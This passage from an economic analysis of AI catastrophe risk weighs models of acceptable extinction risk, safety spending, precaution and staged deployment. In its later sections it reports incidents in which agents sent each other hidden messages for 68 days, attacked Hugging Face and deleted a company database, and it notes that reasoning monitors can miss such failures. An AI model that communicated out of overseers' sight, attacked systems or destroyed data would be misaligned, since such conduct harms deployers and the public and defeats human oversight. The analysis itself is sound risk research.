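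|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone with *γ* at 2 or 3, living longer matters far more than getting richer. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) remarks that people need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television. Death from cancer and death from AI also count equally in the model, so a person should accept a higher risk of one if doing so lowers the risk of the other by more.

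These results suggest that to accept a risk as large as 27 per cent, someone must believe either that extra wealth keeps its value unusually well or that AI will prevent an enormous number of deaths. They do not show that the risk is acceptable, because the doubled lifespan is an assumption.

Neither model describes a decision about today's agents, which offer much smaller gains. For gains of a few per cent, *γ* hardly matters, and the earlier calculation with 400 dollars is a better guide.

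### What to spend on safety

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much would be worth spending if AI development continues. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than the roughly 85,000 dollars the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that amount would be 5 to 10 per cent of income a year, and spending it would be justified if it removed the whole risk.

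In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

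Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The assumption about the effect of spending is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of research improves safety. Gan's scenario for a regulator has the same problem.

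Governments spend far less on at least one comparable danger. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, estimates that the United States spent at most about 3 billion dollars to halve its risk from asteroids. Over ten years this would save about 4,000 American lives on average, at roughly 750,000 dollars each. That is a tenth of the benchmark Chevalier takes from Jones. The calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as killing everyone in the country. Leaving out such strikes raises the figure to about 1.2 million dollars per life, still well below the benchmark.

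Chevalier suggests several explanations. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be unable to judge such small probabilities. Countries may also leave the spending to others, since everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. Only the first would be a reason to spend less on AI safety than Jones recommends. The others suggest governments are spending too little on asteroids.

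### A much lower tolerance for risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a method similar to Jones's but reach a stricter conclusion. They compare a world where people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year with one where AI takes over all major decisions and growth is much faster. In their main case, *γ* is 1.5, AI raises growth to 30 per cent, and future well-being is discounted by 3 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. The limit rises to 45 per cent if *γ* is 1 and falls to about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2.

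The 0.28 per cent depends on an implausibly high value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the acceptable risk in the same case would be about 16 per cent. Anyone defending the 0.28 per cent would have to argue that American agencies undervalue life by a factor of about 70.

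Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with *γ* at 1, society should give up 87.5 per cent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30 per cent growth people would be back at today's living standard in about seven years.

They advise caution about their results. In their model, *γ* stands for both people's attitude to risk and their preference for spreading consumption over time, though the two may differ. It is also unclear how to combine the attitudes of billions of people into one number. Their main case leaves out the possibility that AI lengthens lives, which made the largest difference in Jones's model. They do acknowledge that AI could reduce other causes of death.

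### When the probabilities are guesses

All these methods require a probability of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about it. Growiec and Prettner took most of the estimates below from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. The survey result comes from Jones.

| Source | Chance of catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) | 0.38% |
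| Survey of over 2,500 AI researchers, median | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | about 10% by 2100 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | 70% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | above 95% |

The estimates are not strictly comparable, because the people who gave them had different periods and kinds of catastrophe in mind. Past accuracy is little help in judging them, since nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also have an incentive to forecast optimistically, because they can benefit from the points they earn only if they survive.

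Modest disagreements about each step can produce very different totals. Growiec and Prettner split the question into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), and that initially good goals later go wrong and nobody can correct them (*p*₄). The chance of catastrophe is

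*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent. If *p*₁ is 20 per cent and the other three are 10 per cent, the total is 0.38 per cent, which is the superforecasters' figure.

Some conclusions hold despite this disagreement. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent applied to the next ten years, the best safety budget in Jones's main case would be about 5 per cent of GDP a year. It would fall to zero only if the risk were below about 0.24 per cent. So LeCun could consistently reject such a budget, but most of the people in the table could not, unless they thought the money would do little to reduce the risk.

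A decision about deployment is harder, because it depends on the added risk, for which no comparable list of estimates exists. Some philosophers and economists think people should use a range of probabilities in such cases instead of a single one. Suppose a year of deployment could do anything from lowering the risk by 1 in 20,000 to raising it by 1 in 10,000. With the earlier figures of 200 billion dollars in benefits and 8,000 trillion in losses, deployment is worth 600 billion dollars at one end of the range and minus 600 billion at the other. Because this range includes the break-even point, the proposed rules for deciding with a range disagree about whether to deploy. The decision would be easy if the whole range were on one side of that point.

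The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its worst expected result, which here favours refusing to deploy. The philosopher Isaac Levi would allow any option that is best under at least one probability in the range, so both deploying and refusing are permissible. A third approach gives some weight to each end of the range. With equal weights, the average added risk is exactly 1 in 40,000, and the options tie.

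The worst-case rule favours whichever option has better-known consequences. In this example, the risk without deploying agents is assumed to be known, so the rule favours not deploying them. If society had used agents for years and nobody knew what withdrawing them would do, the same rule could favour continuing to use them.

Adam Elga describes a different problem with Levi's rule in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone has almost no idea whether a certain event will happen. One bet costs her 10 dollars if it does and pays 15 if it doesn't, and a second pays 15 if it does and costs 10 if it doesn't. Together they guarantee a profit of 5 dollars, but if she considers them one at a time, the rule allows her to refuse both. A range of probabilities can represent ignorance accurately, but anyone who needs a definite answer has to weight the probabilities in the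 range, which amounts to choosing a single one.

### Unlimited losses

If a catastrophe were infinitely bad, its exact probability would not matter, because even a tiny chance would outweigh any ordinary benefit. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed how this could happen in an economic model. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance of losing 1 billion dollars, a 1 in 4 chance of losing 2 billion, a 1 in 8 chance of losing 4 billion, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds half a billion to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If each doubling of the loss cut its probability to a third instead of a half, the expected loss would be only 1.5 billion.

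Economists say a risk has a fat tail when the probabilities of larger losses shrink too slowly to offset the growing losses. Weitzman argued that people have too little evidence about extreme climate change to rule out a fat tail. He combined this with the common assumption that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The result, which he called the dismal theorem, is that society should give up almost everything for a little protection.

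William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only in the special case where the tail is fat and consumption near zero is infinitely bad. The second assumption is doubtful, because it implies that people would pay any amount to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin, and they don't. Nordhaus also pointed out that people can learn about a danger and respond before the worst happens.

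This last reply is weaker for AI than for climate change, since a system that escapes control might leave no time to respond. But the rest of Nordhaus's answer applies. In Jones's models, death has a value of zero, so a person can lose at most the value of the years they would have lived. That loss is large but finite, so the expected loss is small if the probability is small enough. Weitzman himself suggested limiting the loss with something like a value of statistical life for all of civilisation, though the answer then depends on the limit chosen. The problem would return for anyone who thought AI could cause something unboundedly worse than extinction, or who counted an unlimited number of future people.

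### Tiny probabilities

Even a finite loss can dominate a decision if it is large enough. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by Yudkowsky that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2009. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. You think the chance of this is only one in a trillion. If the wallet contains $100, your expected gain from handing it over is positive as long as the promised reward is worth more than $100 trillion. Someone who let a tiny chance of an AI catastrophe decide everything might be making the same mistake as someone who hands over the wallet.

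Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. It holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite prize large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain benefit. Few people find this attractive, but it is hard to avoid. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas give an example in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life and can exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of getting any extra life.

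Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to either refuse an exchange that offers vastly more life for a very slight drop in probability, or accept every exchange and still say that the last ticket is worse than the first, which makes their preferences inconsistent. Beckstead and Thomas think every option has serious drawbacks. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that fanaticism is the least bad of them.

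Jones's results raise a similar problem about benefits. If *γ* is 1 or below, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is one reason to prefer a *γ* above 1, which limits how good an outcome can be. Such a limit also protects people from the mugger, but it requires them to refuse one of those apparently sensible exchanges.

A simpler approach is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion, but this can miss a large risk because people can always divide it into smaller parts. The holiday-home company's break-even added risk was about 1 in 270 billion, so the threshold would let it ignore any share of the risk near that figure. If millions of other companies did the same, nobody would count a combined risk that could exceed 1 in 40,000.

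The objection mostly doesn't apply to AI. A total risk of 0.38 per cent is larger than many risks that people routinely insure against, and even risks of 1 in 40,000 are common in safety regulation. The objection is stronger against arguments that rely on trillions of possible future people to offset an extremely small probability.

### Precaution and its own risks

Some people would rather apply the precautionary principle than multiply uncertain probabilities by enormous losses. The principle has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Expected net benefit already satisfies this, since it counts uncertain losses. Stronger forms require whoever introduces a technology to show that it is safe.

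An even stricter rule, called maximin, chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that this rule would be absurd in everyday life. A person who followed it could not fly to another city for a much better job, because the plane might crash.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) therefore limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions taken from the philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner also requires the feared outcome to be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugger. The case of Harsanyi's traveller fails the first two conditions, since plane crashes have well-known probabilities and the new job matters a great deal.

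An attempt to build AI far more capable than people comes closer to meeting the conditions. Expert estimates vary widely, which suggests that the probabilities are unreliable. Extinction is unacceptable, and many experts consider it a realistic possibility. Whether the second condition holds depends on a person's circumstances. If *γ* is 2 or more, a healthy person in a rich country would gain little from becoming much richer. But someone dying of a disease that AI might cure has a great deal to gain.

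Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, is a poor fit for deciding whether to use today's agents. Extinction is the worst outcome of both using and refusing them, because developers could still build a catastrophic system without income from current agents. The rule therefore favours neither option. Choosing between them requires at least a rough idea of how much each changes the probability of extinction.

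Cass Sunstein raises a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Since every option carries some risk, a strong precautionary principle would forbid all of them, including precaution itself. Delaying a new medicine, for example, may prevent deaths from side effects but cause deaths among patients who needed it. He argues that people overlook this because they focus on some dangers and ignore others. Sunstein still supports a limited form of maximin for the worst catastrophes when nobody can assign probabilities, as long as people also consider the costs and dangers of precaution.

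If AI would halve a yearly death rate of 1 per cent, as in Jones's second model, delaying it by a year would lead to about 40 million more deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Counting only people now alive, and treating all deaths alike, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least half a percentage point. A smaller reduction would be enough if we counted years of life lost instead of deaths, because most of the 40 million would be old, while extinction would kill people of all ages.

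The harm from delaying cures should count in a decision about current agents only to the extent that using them brings the cures closer. Likewise, the risk of catastrophe should count only to the extent that using them adds to it. Someone who argues that revenue from booking agents hastens dangerous AI should also count the benefits that the revenue hastens, and a developer that claims credit for future cures should count its share of the added risk.

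### People now alive and future generations

So far the comparison has mainly included people alive today. Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue for 1,000 years with 8 billion people at a time, each living for 80 years. That would add 100 billion lives to the present 8 billion and make the loss 13.5 times as large. The break-even risk for a year's use of agents would fall from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 540,000. If humanity would otherwise continue for a million years, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 500 million.

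People disagree about whether to count the lives of people not yet born. Some philosophers hold that nobody is harmed by never existing, so extinction is bad only for those who die in it. Others see no reason why a life should matter less because it comes later. Jones's argument for spending on safety does not depend on this dispute, since its main estimate counts only people now alive. If society also valued one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of safety spending would rise from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

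Jones's earlier paper includes a case where counting future people does not favour caution. The table shows the highest acceptable risk, assuming that AI brings infinite consumption and *γ* is 2.

| Weight on the future | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.1% | 30% |
| Much greater | 3.1% | 91% |

Greater concern for the future makes people more cautious in the first column, but in the second it makes them accept a 91 per cent chance of extinction, because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster for ever. Jones also gives a less extreme example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting of the future. If lifespans double, so does the population, and someone who wants the largest total well-being should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

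Both results depend on there being more people. If people in a crowded world responded to longer lives by having fewer children, the total number of years lived might not change. Someone who cared only about that total would then see no benefit in longer lives, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards the first column. The 91 per cent therefore seems to result from the population assumption, and seems a poor reason to take a large gamble on behalf of future generations.

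Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. But only the first could end humanity, so anyone who values future generations should consider it worse. Jones accepts that this could justify more caution.

The right choice also differs among people now alive. With *γ* at 2, a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption for the average American, 2.5 times for someone who consumes half as much, and 13 times for someone who consumes twice as much. If AI brought 10 per cent growth and a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the poorest of the three should accept it and the other two should refuse. At a risk of 1 per cent, only the richest should refuse. A rule based on the American average would therefore be too cautious for much of the world, at least if poorer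 people received their share of the growth.

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide for everyone, and think these people are unusually willing to risk catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent while running a company that builds ever more capable systems. By Jones's figures, a risk that high is acceptable only if extra wealth keeps most of its value as people get richer or if AI greatly lengthens lives. A developer could still use the marginal-risk argument, but that argument covers only the risk the developer adds, not the 10 to 25 per cent.

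## Deploying now, later or in stages

People who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can wait until they know more, or start on a small scale and watch what happens, without settling the disagreement first. Whether either is worth doing depends mostly on where the missing knowledge would come from.

### What waiting is worth

In this invented example, agents bring society a benefit of $10 billion in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that they prove harmful, in which case full deployment causes an irreversible loss of $150 billion.

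Deploying agents immediately has a benefit of 20 and an average harm of 15, for a net value of 5. If society instead waits one period and researchers learn in the meantime whether agents are harmful, it deploys only in the 90 per cent of cases where they are safe, and waiting is worth 9. But if people can learn whether agents are harmful only by using them, society knows no more after waiting. Deploying in the second period would then have a benefit of 10 and an average harm of 15, so society never deploys and waiting is worth nothing.

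In the first period, a trial at one-tenth scale brings in 1 and costs 1.5 on average. If it reveals the truth, the second period is again worth 9, for a net total of 8.5.

| Choice | Truth emerges without use | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere at once | 5 | 5 |
| Wait one period | 9 | 0 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Option value is what society gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the principle in 1974. Arrow and Fisher were writing about whether to develop natural land. They showed that people who replace an uncertain outcome with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they do not mind risk. In the first column, deploying at once is worth 5 on average, but waiting is worth 4 more because it keeps open the choice not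 to deploy.

The trial is this valuable only because it always exposes a harmful agent. If it does so with probability *r*, and society expands whenever the trial goes well, the trial is worth 12.5*r* − 4. At *r* = 0.5 that is 2.25, less than deploying everywhere at once. The trial is the better choice only if it exposes at least 72 per cent of harmful agents.

Small trials may fall far short of that. The holiday-home company could let its agent work alone for three months, or about 500 database tasks. The company would learn a lot about everyday mistakes but would have only a 0.25 per cent chance of seeing a wipe that happens once in 200,000 tasks.

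### When time alone reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study the case where waiting gives information about the risk of disaster. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would damage the sectors using it, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, even if no one is using the technology.

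If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are yearly output with the old and new technologies, so the left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, *μλ* is the chance per year that a disaster arrives, and *η* is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is a stuck sector's loss, which is its old output plus any damage beyond its new output. *δ* is the damage as a multiple of new output, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

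In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The last column of the table gives Acemoglu and Lensman's results, and the other figures follow from their formula.

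| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Sectors switched after 30 years | All sectors switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | after 18 years | 29% | after about 40 years |
| 3.8% a year | after 9 years | 14% | after almost 60 years |

Society should start adopting the faster-growing technology earlier, because it soon outperforms the old one. Adoption should then proceed more slowly, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities and because delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far ahead. With growth of 3.8 per cent and a discount rate of 4 per cent, a year's output 50 years from now counts for 90 per cent as much as this year's, so giving up a few early years hardly changes the total. With growth of 2.6 per cent, output 50 years from now counts for only half as much as this year's.

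The result depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back (*η* = 0), the right side would be zero and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. A company is close to that position if it keeps a backup and a few engineers who know the system. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent the harmful uses, and that nobody knows the values of their main parameters.

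In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with the most dangerous uses if those are the most profitable. A tax at the same rate for every sector would delay adoption everywhere without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date, while letting firms in other sectors decide for themselves.

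### When only use reveals it

If harm shows up only in use, delay teaches nobody anything. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from that assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. (The economist Joshua Gans is a different person from Li Gan, whose scenario for a regulator appears above and below.)

The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering that harmful agents are harmful equals the scale of use, so using them at a tenth of full scale gives a 10 per cent chance. Suppose again that agents bring in 10 a period at full scale, but that harmful ones now also cause 150 in harm in each period. If the chance of harm is 10 per cent and society can withdraw the agents, full use in the first period loses 5 on average. It also reveals whether the agents are harmful, which makes the second period worth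 9 on average, for a total of 4. A trial at one-tenth scale loses only 0.5 on average, but would usually reveal too little for society to risk expanding.

The next table shows how widely society should use agents in the first period if both periods count equally. The figures come from maximising Gans's expressions for total value, not from the solutions printed in the January 2024 draft, because two of those solutions do not follow from the expressions.

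| Chance that agents are harmful | Society can withdraw them | Society cannot withdraw them |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 68% |
| 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% |

Gradual release is best only in the middle of the last column, where society has to use agents to learn about them but cannot reverse that use. At 7 per cent, using agents does slightly more harm than good on average in any one period, but some use is still worthwhile because society learns from it.

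The most questionable assumption is that people notice harm only in proportion to how widely agents are used. A trial with a thousand customers may reveal a common fault as reliably as use by a million, while exposing far fewer people to it. But rare faults, and faults that emerge only when many agents interact, may not appear until a million customers use the agents.

Agents seem to fit neither extreme. AISI learned a lot about how models behave from 122 test runs that involved no customers. But PocketOS lost its database through a combination of faults in real systems that a laboratory would be unlikely to reproduce. Gans advises planners who wait to make sure that someone does the research in the meantime.

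### Limits on speed

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They also allow for side effects that appear only after wide use has lasted long enough, which could include dependence on agents.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back down. The firm knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator, but it gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator cannot tell exactly what the firm knows or wants. They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping scale at each date, and raising or holding the cap depending on what it has learned. The regulator sets the cap at the scale where it would stop if it ran the technology itself. In the earlier example, the cap would be one tenth in the first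 period and full scale in the second if the trial goes well.

The proof relies on the firm being more eager to deploy than society is. If such a firm chooses to stay below the cap, it must have a good reason, perhaps bad news of its own, and society gains from its restraint too. So the regulator doesn't need to tax or penalise anything below the cap. Of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace.

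The argument fails if the firm is more cautious than society, for instance because it fears lawsuits but cannot charge for benefits to the public. Society could then lose out when the firm's caution keeps it below the cap. The model also has only one firm, so no rival can overtake it, and it assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has spread.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be. In the 2 June 2026 version of their paper, they suggest that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm. The Medicare breach happened later that month, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. An adaptive limit is meant to be adjusted in response to such news, but these two cases show that the news can arrive late.

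### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress

A cap on monthly risk does not set the length of the pause, and a rival may not leave the developer much time. Gan therefore asks how a developer could stay under a risk ceiling while delaying by no more than 12 months. In the scenario, the developer first spends a year on safety research alone. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it has four times as much at the end of that year. Capability research that would have taken half of its chips now takes an eighth, so the developer can follow its original path exactly a year late while putting the other seven eighths into safety.

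This plan meets both limits if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. That is not far above the 57 per cent that any plan would need. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months but lose only 13 per cent of the value of five years' services, because models are much better and chips far more plentiful at the end. If safety research is as productive as assumed, customers lose about 4 per cent under a version of the plan with 7.5 months of learning.

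This plan could fail for three reasons. If computing power grew more slowly, the developer would have less of it to spare for safety when it resumed. A ceiling on risk also requires assessors to measure the monthly chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to do. Finally, the plan works only if what researchers learn from today's models still protects people from much stronger ones.

### What release has taught so far

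Developers have long argued that they and the public learn from iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing models one after another. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

How much people have learned from releasing agents depends on the kind of incident. When an agent deletes a database, deployers notice almost immediately, and the lessons are specific, as they were for PocketOS. These lessons are a benefit of external deployment, though a firm could have learned much the same by testing the agent on copied data.

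Quieter misbehaviour took much longer to find. OpenAI's agents, for example, had been leaving each other messages for 68 days before an alert exposed the full extent. If a stage lasts a month and the next one begins before anyone has read the logs, the developer expands the deployment without learning what the stage was supposed to show.

Suppose problems take three months on average to surface and have the same chance of surfacing each month until they do. A one-month trial would expose about 28 per cent of harmful agents. Exposing the 72 per cent that the earlier example requires would take almost four months. A developer could shorten the trial by searching the logs more thoroughly, which may be cheaper than waiting.

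Most of the lessons about quieter misbehaviour came from tests and from developers' own staff, not from customers. This weakens the claim that developers need wide release to learn, and supports a different kind of staging, in which a model spends longer in isolated tests and limited internal work before customers get it.

Release lets people see what agents can do and prepare for it, but it teaches them little about failures that only the developer can see. The public needs developers to disclose those failures. It learned about the Hugging Face attack because the two companies published what had happened, whereas Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's released products.

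### Whether the lessons carry over

Some lessons from current agents should hold for stronger systems. Credentials that do not permit deletion will prevent an agent from deleting anything, however capable it is, unless it can get around them. Other lessons may become outdated. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would, by OpenAI's account, have caught the Hugging Face attack early, but it would have missed much of Astra's shortfall in safety work.

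How well knowledge carries over also affects when to pause. Gan gives a simple test for one more month of delay, if the developer then continues as it would have done. The month lowers the total danger if

*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is roughly the share of later danger that a month's safety research removes, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger of keeping the current model running. *A* and *w* are cumulative and monthly hazards, and a cumulative hazard *H* means a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). At the start of the scenario, *m* is 0.086 and *A* is 1.386 (a 75 per cent chance), so the month removes 0.119 and adds only 0.002. Just before the end of month 16 the balance reverses, because the current model has become dangerous and little remains for new knowledge to protect.

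On these figures, an early pause is best. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive or if knowledge gained early stops applying. The table shows the best time to begin a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability researchers' chips to safety work.

| Safety research at the end of the period | Early knowledge that still applies | Best start | Chance of catastrophe |
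|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | all | at once | 15% |
| Three times as productive | all | at once | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | half | month 2 | 31% |
| Three times as productive | half | month 9 | 27% |

Even in the last row, pausing at once would leave a chance of 30 per cent, only 3 percentage points worse. Losing safety knowledge between generations of models does far more damage than bad timing, because it roughly doubles the remaining risk whenever the pause begins. Nobody has measured how much of that knowledge survives, and measuring it would help a regulator more than finding the best month to pause.

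### The cost of delay

Any delay also means losing benefits. If today's agents are worth 200 billion dollars a year, as in the earlier illustration, a month without them costs about 17 billion dollars. The larger claimed benefits are those that later systems might bring, especially for health.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that delay itself kills. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if the chance *x*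 that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Never launching is an unrealistic alternative, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Someone with 40 years left to live has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year of waiting. If a launch has an 80 per cent chance of success, waiting a year therefore lowers that person's chance of reaching the long life by about 2 percentage points. The wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of the launch by more than those 2 points.

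With an initial risk of 50 per cent, this implies a wait of about four years if safety research halves the risk each year, and about nine if it removes a tenth a year. If it removes a hundredth a year, the best choice is to launch at once. An early launch is favoured both when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the wait is soon over. Discounting the future makes the best delay longer, since the extra centuries then count for less. For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

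*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* had earlier reached the milder conclusion that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival would accept even higher risks. Better safety techniques might then lead them to launch sooner, so the total risk would not always fall.

Bostrom's result depends on counting only people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that the paper leaves out important factors, such as the aim of minimising extinction risk for its own sake. One commenter on the paper expects people to quote it anyway as a general argument for speed. The reply, apparently Bostrom's, is that counting only people now alive may be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects the conclusion as "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so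 the calculation is meant to extend lives like his, but he fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

The acceptable risk also depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years of life, much as it depended on longer lives in Jones's models. Someone who doubted that superintelligence would end ageing, or who valued the eleventh century of life less than the first, would accept a much lower risk. As with other delayed cures, these lives count against withdrawing today's agents only to the extent that withdrawal would postpone the launch of superintelligence.

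### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Like Bostrom, Amodei emphasises illness. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He takes this as a reason to want the benefits of AI urgently, but not as a reason to build it faster than developers can control it.

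The Indian Express reports that Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the making of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warns that within six to twelve months, stronger misaligned agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

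His plan has three steps, none of which would halt training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

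Amodei and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would accept some delay and think a year or two could be enough in many cases. But Bostrom would mostly delay once the dangerous capability exists, whereas Amodei wants to delay on the way there. Gan's table suggests that the better timing depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to later ones. If they do, early delay is at least as good as late delay, and it doesn't rely on anyone stopping at the last moment. If they mostly don't, a good part of the waiting should come later.

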